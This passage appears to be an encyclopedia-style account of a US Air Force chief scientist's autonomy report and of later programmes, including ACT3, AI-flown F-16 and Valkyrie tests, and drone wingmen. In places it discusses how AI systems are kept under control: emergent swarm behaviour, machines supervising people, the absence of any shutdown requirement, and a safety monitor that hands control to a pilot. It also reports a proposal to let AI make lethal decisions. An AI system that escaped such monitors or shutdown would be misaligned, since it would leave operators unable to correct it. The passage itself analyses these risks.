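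Much of the material on people comes from Volume I. Zacharias repeated Endsley's five problems with automation and noted that four of them concern how people work with a machine. He kept her account of calibrated trust and her model of situation awareness, although he acknowledged that psychologists disagree about the model. Some describe awareness as a continuous cycle between a person and the environment, with less attention to stages of mental processing. Endsley had answered her critics in a 2015 journal issue devoted to the model.

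Most of the new material concerns how machines reason and learn. Zacharias covered testing, which Endsley had planned for Volume III, only in a short appendix. He also made recommendations on how to organise the research, having found none in seven earlier studies.

The emphasis moved from supporting airmen towards giving machines more responsibility. In her foreword, Endsley left authority and responsibility for warfare with airmen. Zacharias wanted machines that could supervise people when the situation called for it, and gave the example of a group of aircraft with an autonomous leader. The Air Force's concept for 2035 had put human battle managers in control of many self-coordinating vehicles. *The Way Forward* calls this "probably upside down", because Zacharias thought machines should be central to managing the battle as well as operating the vehicles. He was also more hopeful about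 the brittleness of software, which he thought the revival of AI was starting to address.

Both volumes treat the machine as a teammate, and the evidence for this comparison is mixed. In its favour, Zacharias cited a Pentagon study of chess that found that people who set the strategy and left the tactics to a computer were overwhelmingly strong. Chess players can see the whole board, unlike combatants, so the result is weak evidence about war. But he also reported an experiment by Demir and colleagues in which human-machine teams offered and requested less information than all-human teams.

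Calling a machine a teammate may also lead people to credit it with more understanding than it has. In the 1960s, a simple program called ELIZA, which rearranged what users typed and repeated it back, fooled many of them into treating it as a psychoanalyst. Zacharias shared Endsley's concern about human-like features, though he thought they could also make cooperation easier. He cited computer scientist Toby Walsh's proposal that a machine should identify itself as a machine at the start of any interaction. Zacharias himself proposed better interfaces and joint training, which would help people learn a machine's limits but would not improve its understanding.

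### Emergence against trust

Emergence is the least settled part of the scheme. Zacharias asked for group behaviour that the original design did not necessarily anticipate. In the test he cited, a designer describes the rules each machine follows, and an observer who knows those rules watches the group. The behaviour counts as emergent if the observer is surprised by it and cannot easily see how the rules produce it. This appears to conflict with another part of the report, because *The Way Forward* lists reliable operation with "no surprises" among the qualities that make people trust a system.

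Zacharias knew that emergence could be dangerous. In chapter 2 he quoted the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which considered unintended interactions among intelligent machines, and between machines and people, one of the largest risks of AI. Machines from different services may also have to work together with no single designer in charge, while an enemy tries to disrupt them. Zacharias called for research to limit the range of possible outcomes but offered no method for doing so. Designers mostly found suitable rules by trial and error in simulation.

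Another passage in the same chapter makes the problem harder by urging researchers to pursue strong emergence, which people could not deduce from the parts at all. It distinguishes this from weak emergence, which people could potentially predict from the parts.

Chapter 3 does not resolve the conflict. Its account of transparency mostly concerns a machine that explains its own reasoning to a person. Even if every machine in a swarm could do that, the explanations might not account for what the swarm does as a whole. One challenge the chapter lists in making machines into teammates is keeping them predictable without making them less adaptable, but there it refers readers back to the section on emergence, which leaves the question to future research.

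Appendix I covers testing in four pages. Zacharias described it as identifying some aspects of the problem and potential directions for the future. He called for research on testing but made no detailed recommendations, because he considered autonomous systems "moving targets" whose surroundings, behaviour and software would all change.

A partial answer is that behaviour can surprise its designers at first and still be regular enough for operators to learn. People who have watched a few flocks can predict that the birds will form a wedge, even though no bird plans it. The Air Force could run a swarm many times in simulation, keep the rules that produce stable patterns and train crews to recognise them. This would work best for machines with fixed rules in familiar conditions, and much less well if the machines kept learning or an enemy created conditions that the simulations had missed.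 Zacharias wanted machines that could both keep learning and handle such conditions.

### Catastrophic risk

Zacharias gave little space to the larger dangers of AI. He cited a 2017 study by Allen and Chan for Harvard's Belfer Center, which compared AI's potential to that of nuclear weapons and recommended "managing catastrophic risks" through treaty restrictions and fail-safe systems. He called his own goal "much narrower" and focused on how autonomous systems should perform and how the Air Force should develop them.

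That limit is reasonable for an engineering book, but some of the risk falls within it. *The Way Forward* notes that as teams of people and machines grow, it may be hard to tell "who is controlling whom", but Zacharias did not pursue the point. He also repeated a warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, that people who cannot effectively interfere with a machine had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want. He discussed benevolence, the belief that a machine means its human partner no harm, as a part of trust, and he pointed to other researchers' work on machine ethics. But none of his eleven requirements, as he defined them, deals with a machine's values or with ensuring that people can shut it down.

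### A review from the Navy

James Landreth, a US Navy lieutenant commander, reviewed the book for the U.S. Air Force's Air University Press, which had published it. He praised it as a reference work and thought its common definitions would help engineers, computer scientists and neuroscientists work together. He mainly criticized Zacharias for proposing a complete redesign of how the military fights without explicitly linking it to combat efficiency. Landreth argued that to justify the cost of replacing existing systems, advocates must show that autonomous systems can do required military tasks faster, better, more cheaply or more safely.

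He also doubted that autonomy would reduce the number of people needed, since complex military programmes have a mixed record on such promises. He suggested measures that would allow comparisons, such as hours of reconnaissance flight per pilot. Zacharias had conceded part of this criticism in *The Way Forward*, where he wrote that the Air Force had yet to measure how autonomous systems would affect the success of its missions.

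Finally, Landreth objected to using Amazon and Uber as models for organising military information. Both companies grew by using things that already existed, such as the postal service and people's own cars. The military can borrow commercial computing in much the same way, but he saw little comparable infrastructure for tasks such as long-range strikes against defended targets.

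## What the Air Force did with the recommendations

Much of the last chapter of *The Way Forward* advises AFRL on how to organise its work on autonomy. Zacharias and his co-authors recommended a new team inside the laboratory, ten times as many AI staff, shared data storage, a three-step method for developing systems and a common platform for using them. AFRL created the team and built a small part of the platform. There is less evidence that it acted on the other proposals.

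| Proposal or forecast | Outcome | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| A small autonomy team inside AFRL | ACT3, at work since 2018 | Documented |
| Knowledge Platform | A software toolkit for AI developers | Documented, for a small part of the idea |
| Tenfold growth in AI staff by 2022 | A team of more than 30, with no known total for AFRL | No link found beyond that team |
| Central data storage | Data tools inside the toolkit | No link found |
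| Wargame, simulate, then prototype | AI pilots that train in simulation before they fly | Same direction, already under way |
| Buying AI as "plug-ins" | Separate purchases of drones and their software | No link found |
| Loyal wingman | Collaborative Combat Aircraft, not yet in service | Same direction, already under way |

### The Autonomy Capabilities Team

AFRL divides most of its scientists among technology directorates for fields such as sensors, materials and munitions. Zacharias and his co-authors thought this held back autonomy, which needs people from several fields. They wrote that joint projects achieved only a small part of their potential because nobody had clear authority over the staff. The projects that succeeded depended on a "cooperation of the willing".

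*The Way Forward* proposed an Autonomy Capabilities Team (ACT) of about 30 people on loan from the directorates. The team would be separate from the directorates and report directly to AFRL's commander. A colonel would manage it, and a senior scientist would have almost complete control of the research, including the power to hire and fire. The paper adapted the team's 14 working rules from those of the Skunk Works, the Lockheed unit that built the Air Force's first jet fighter. The rules called for few reports, tight limits on outside access and dedicated funding. The paper also proposed spending 90 percent of personnel costs on product work and 10 percent on management.

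AFRL's Autonomy Capability Team 3 (ACT3) was at work ten months before the sequel that proposed it came out. Steven Rogers, one of the sequel's co-authors, spoke to Inside Defense as head of the team on 7 May 2018. According to Heck's article for AFRL's public affairs office, *AFRL senior autonomy scientist receives presidential civilian award*, Zacharias asked Rogers late in 2015 to become senior scientist for Air Force autonomy and help write the sequel, and the Secretary and the Chief of Staff signed an endorsement of ACT3 in 2018 after Rogers briefed them. The "3" refers to the third act of a play, which resolves the conflict.

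This is the best-documented effect of Zacharias's term on the laboratory, but AFRL's own people had a large part in it. They helped write a report recommending that AFRL put a senior autonomy scientist in charge of a new team, and Rogers, who held that title, got the job. According to AFRL's *ACT3 QUEST TALKS* (2024), by January 2024 the team's chief technology officer was co-author Michael Mendenhall, and its chief scientist was Gilbert Peterson, apparently the third co-author, listed in the report as Bert Peterson.

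These authors knew the laboratory's problems first-hand, and their diagnosis may well have been right. But ACT3 is weak evidence that a chief scientist persuaded AFRL to change, since some of the laboratory's senior researchers probably wanted such a team already. Zacharias gave Rogers a role and backed the proposal with the authority of his office. AFRL might have created something similar without him, though perhaps later or with less support from senior leaders.

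ACT3 resembles the proposal in size. The Journal-News, an Ohio newspaper, reported that Rogers led more than 30 researchers and could draw on anyone in AFRL. ACT3's independence is less clear. Aviation Week's *AFRL Opens New Office To Focus On AI-Piloted Aircraft Problems* placed it inside the Sensors Directorate, where Rogers also had a post, although AFRL now lists it separately from the directorates. Heck describes the ACT3 model as five practices, including a strong in-house team and quick pilot projects. The 90 percent target is not among them, and there is no sign that AFRL ever measured it.

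Major Michael Seal was an early director of ACT3, and Matthew Muha took over in August 2022, according to an AFRL biography. AFRL still listed the team among its organisations in April 2026.

### What ACT3 has produced

ACT3's first public project was an autonomous fighter, which Rogers called "the big moonshot". He planned to put machine learning into an older aircraft such as the F-16, then into a newer one, and hoped to show promise within 18 months. The team later aimed to fly its aircraft against a human pilot in July 2021. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's AI centre, doubted that it would meet that date, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force to Test Fighter Drone Against Human Pilot*. He pointed out that companies had spent billions on driverless cars without getting a fully autonomous one on the road.

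AI software flew a real fighter in December 2022, when a joint Pentagon team made 12 test flights in the X-62A, a modified F-16, according to AFRL. On 25 July 2023, software from ACT3's air combat programme flew an XQ-58A Valkyrie for three hours. AFRL called this the first flight of its machine-learning software on that aircraft. The Valkyrie is a low-cost jet drone of the kind Zacharias had described to Congress in 2015.

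The programme's manager, Terry Wilson, explained the method at a conference (AFRL, 2022). The software uses reinforcement learning, practising for millions of simulated hours to learn which tactics earn a reward. The team combines these tactics with hand-written rules, then compares the software's performance in simulation and in the air. On the X-62A, a separate program monitors for commands that would put the aircraft in an unsafe state and hands control to a safety pilot. Zacharias had told Congress that AFRL was working on checks of this kind.

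*The Way Forward*, which Zacharias co-wrote, recommended that in the short term the Air Force minimise its spending on autonomous vehicles and concentrate on "autonomy at rest". The paper argued that this would avoid the high cost of proving aircraft safe to fly, and that the Air Force might be able to adopt what commercial companies developed for airliners. ACT3 also worked on decision aids and business software, but its best-known results are in autonomous vehicles, the area its founders had wanted to play down.

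The Knowledge Platform was the most ambitious proposal in the report. Engineers now connect particular sensors to particular weapons through fixed links, so each new combination needs new connections. The platform would match any source of information with whoever could interpret it, and then with whoever could act on it, much as Uber matches passengers with drivers. Each participant could be a person or a machine, in the air, in space or on a computer network.

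ACT3 built something much smaller. A 2019 AFRL fact sheet describes the Air Force Cognitive Engine, a set of tools for developing AI, which would store examples and lessons in a "Knowledge Platform". The 2024 version, AFRL's *AIR AND SPACE FORCE COGNITIVE ENGINE*, still used that phrase. By April 2026 the phrase no longer appeared on the team's web page, AFRL's *QuEST EVENT*, which describes software that helps researchers find data and use large computers. This software is useful to people who build AI, but it does not connect sensors to weapons across the Air Force.

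The same page has praise for ACT3 from well-known AI researchers, including Marvin Minsky. Minsky died in January 2016, more than two years before Rogers described the team to the press, so he could only have seen an early version of its design.

Heck makes the largest claim for the report, crediting it with a "reformulation" of more than $1 billion of investment in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. Fiscal year 2018 began in October 2017, seventeen months before publication, so only a draft could have influenced the earliest spending. Heck does not list the programmes or explain how the report changed them, and the word "reformulation" suggests that AFRL rearranged money it already had. The claim comes from AFRL's press office, in an article honouring one of the co-authors, so it needs outside support, and none has appeared.

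### Staff, data and prototypes

The authors thought AFRL was badly short of AI expertise. They estimated that perhaps fewer than ten of its roughly 5,000 workers could match the leading researchers in universities and companies. They wanted AFRL to expand its AI staff from about 20 in 2018 to 200 by 2022. Recruits would take a short course at the Air Force Institute of Technology and then learn on the job in the ACT, and the Air Force would offer special incentives to keep them.

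ACT3's 30 or so researchers are the only visible progress towards that number. *'Let the AI do it'* (Stassis, 2026) cites a report that the shortage was still a concern in April 2026, when the Air Force released a plan to recruit and retain AI professionals. Nothing connects that plan to *The Way Forward*.

The report recommended that the Air Force's chief data officer, whose post had recently been created, find storage for data from air, space and cyber operations, with a curator in each organisation that produced it. ACT3's toolkit meets part of this need within the laboratory by helping researchers find and package data, but nothing has emerged to link the report to any central Air Force data store.

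Under the development method, planners would first use a wargame to find a problem that autonomy might solve, then test possible solutions in simulation, and finally build a prototype of the best one. The proposal acknowledged that another Air Force office, for strategic planning and experimentation, was doing similar work. That office later became a partner in ACT3's air combat programme, which follows the last two steps. AFRL was therefore extending an existing practice. The main difficulty was simulation capacity. At the 2022 conference, the test engineer Dale Parsons said the Air Force needed tens of thousands of simulation runs for every flight, far more than it could supply.

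At the conference, Lieutenant Colonel Robert Waller, a test officer, warned that people from different backgrounds were using the same technical words to mean completely different things. Zacharias had hoped the common framework would solve this problem, but more than three years after publication, it had not given the people testing autonomous aircraft a shared vocabulary.

### The 2019 strategies and the missing volume

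The Air Force issued a science and technology strategy and an AI strategy in 2019. There is no known evidence that either drew on *The Way Forward*. Heck describes the report only as part of the strategy that ACT3 itself follows.

AFRL carried out part of the science and technology strategy through a new Transformational Capabilities Office, according to Space War. The office managed some of the Vanguards, large programmes meant to change how the Air Force fights. In Breaking Defense's *AFRL Top Tech Picks?* (2019), the laboratory's commander, Major General William Cooley, named AI, autonomy and sensor networks as likely subjects. The overlap with Zacharias's recommendations is weak evidence of his influence, because autonomy had been an AFRL priority since at least its 2013 strategy.

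The delay probably reduced the effect of *The Way Forward*. The report appeared 33 months late, after Zacharias had lost his direct access to the Secretary and the Chief of Staff. The first year of the four-year staffing plan had already passed. The published text still described the ACT as something the Air Force might set up, although ACT3 had been running since the previous spring. The proposal for the team survived because Rogers was still there to argue for it. The staffing and data proposals needed support from outside AFRL, and nobody seems to have taken them up.

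The promised third volume seems never to have appeared. In January 2024, AFRL released an hour-long video in which ACT3's leaders were still discussing the second volume.

### From loyal wingman to Collaborative Combat Aircraft

In May 2016 Zacharias told reporters that the Air Force had asked companies for ideas for a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies with a crewed one. He expected a demonstration in 2020 or 2021, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A year earlier, before Zacharias took the job, Endsley had described uncrewed escorts carrying extra weapons for a human flight leader to aim, the magazine reported.

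Zacharias was also less committed to the loyal wingman than his remarks to reporters suggest. *The Way Forward* lists it among problems for researchers to work on, but the same chapter quotes the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which used the loyal wingman as an example of unambitious thinking. The office objected that a robot wingman does more of what the Air Force already does, when AI might make entirely new ways of fighting possible.

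AFRL pursued the wingman idea through Skyborg, a Vanguard programme for autonomous aircraft that team with crewed ones. Its partnership with test units led to the Valkyrie flight of 2023. In 2022 Wilson had said that his team wanted to supply software for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), the Air Force's programme to buy such drones in quantity. Fortune (2024) reported that the Air Force wanted more than 1,000 uncrewed warplanes, with the first operating by 2028. In July 2025 AFRL described a training event in Florida in which pilots of an F-16 and an F-15E flew with autonomous aircraft.

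The programme moved from experiments towards production in 2026. In June, Anduril and General Atomics won contracts to build the first aircraft, and six other companies were to compete to develop the autonomy software (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). Up to six designs could go forward in the next round, whose concept phase may end by May 2027 (Novelly, 2026, *Up to six designs could move ahead in Air Force's next robot-wingman*). In October, an F-22 pilot gave high-level directives to Anduril's FQ-44 in flight (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*).

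Harper (2026) reported in *Air Force starting to game out sustainment framework for CCA drones* that the aircraft were not yet in service that month and that officials were in the early stages of planning their maintenance. AFRL and Air Combat Command also flew another drone, the XQ-67A, over the Nevada test range to try out autonomous teaming, according to Singsit (2026) in *AFRL, ACC fly XQ-67A drone to test autonomous teaming*.

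*The Way Forward*, which Zacharias co-wrote, advised the Air Force to stop buying complete AI systems and to buy "plug-ins" that fit a common architecture. One feature of the CCA programme, for which the Air Force sought $1 billion in fiscal year 2027, closely matches this advice. The programme buys aircraft and software separately so that it can upgrade the software quickly, according to *USAF's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* (Host, 2026). But no source traces this policy to the report, and separating software from hardware is common in engineering. Zacharias's firmest connection to the CCA is through ACT3, whose air combat team meant its software for these aircraft. Whether the winning companies will use any of it is unclear.

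### Trust and human control in 2026

Endsley and Zacharias both assumed that airmen would have to learn how far to trust their machines. DARPA built its Air Combat Evolution programme on the same premise. DARPA says a pilot must be able to trust the software in a close-range dogfight before the two fight at longer distances. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reported that by September 2026 AI was routinely flying mock dogfights at close range, and that longer distances were next.

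Whether airmen more widely would trust AI was still an open question that month. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the Air Force's plans depended on that trust, and that leaders and operators would need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with AI agents. This supports the emphasis on joint training in *The Way Forward*. It also suggests that the steady rise in pilots' trust in Auto GCAS was a poor guide to how quickly trust in more general systems would grow.

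Frank Kendall, who was Secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025 and had flown in an AI-controlled F-16, has questioned how long people should keep the final decision. According to Stassis, he argued at a Mitchell Institute event in July 2026 that the Air Force should "let the AI do it" once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill. He pointed out that human operators are not perfect either.

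Kendall is right that machines should be compared with real people, who make fatal mistakes under stress. But the limits of testing that Zacharias described to Congress make it hard to know when a machine has become better than people. A machine could make fewer mistakes than people in trials and then fail badly against an enemy who does something new. Somebody would still have to set the machine's goals and judge its results, as Endsley had argued.

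### The chief scientist's office since 2018

Later chief scientists kept autonomy on the agenda. Norris reports in *USAF Chief Scientist Urges Focus On Autonomy Deployment* that one of them predicted the service's next step would be tactical autonomy and teaming between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The most recent chief scientist, Victoria Coleman, left in July 2024, and the Air Force had apparently not named a successor by late 2026. The post was vacant when the Air Force awarded the contracts for its first drone wingmen. It still exists, since the Air Force reissued the directive on the chief scientist's duties in 2025 and still assigns the office a military assistant.
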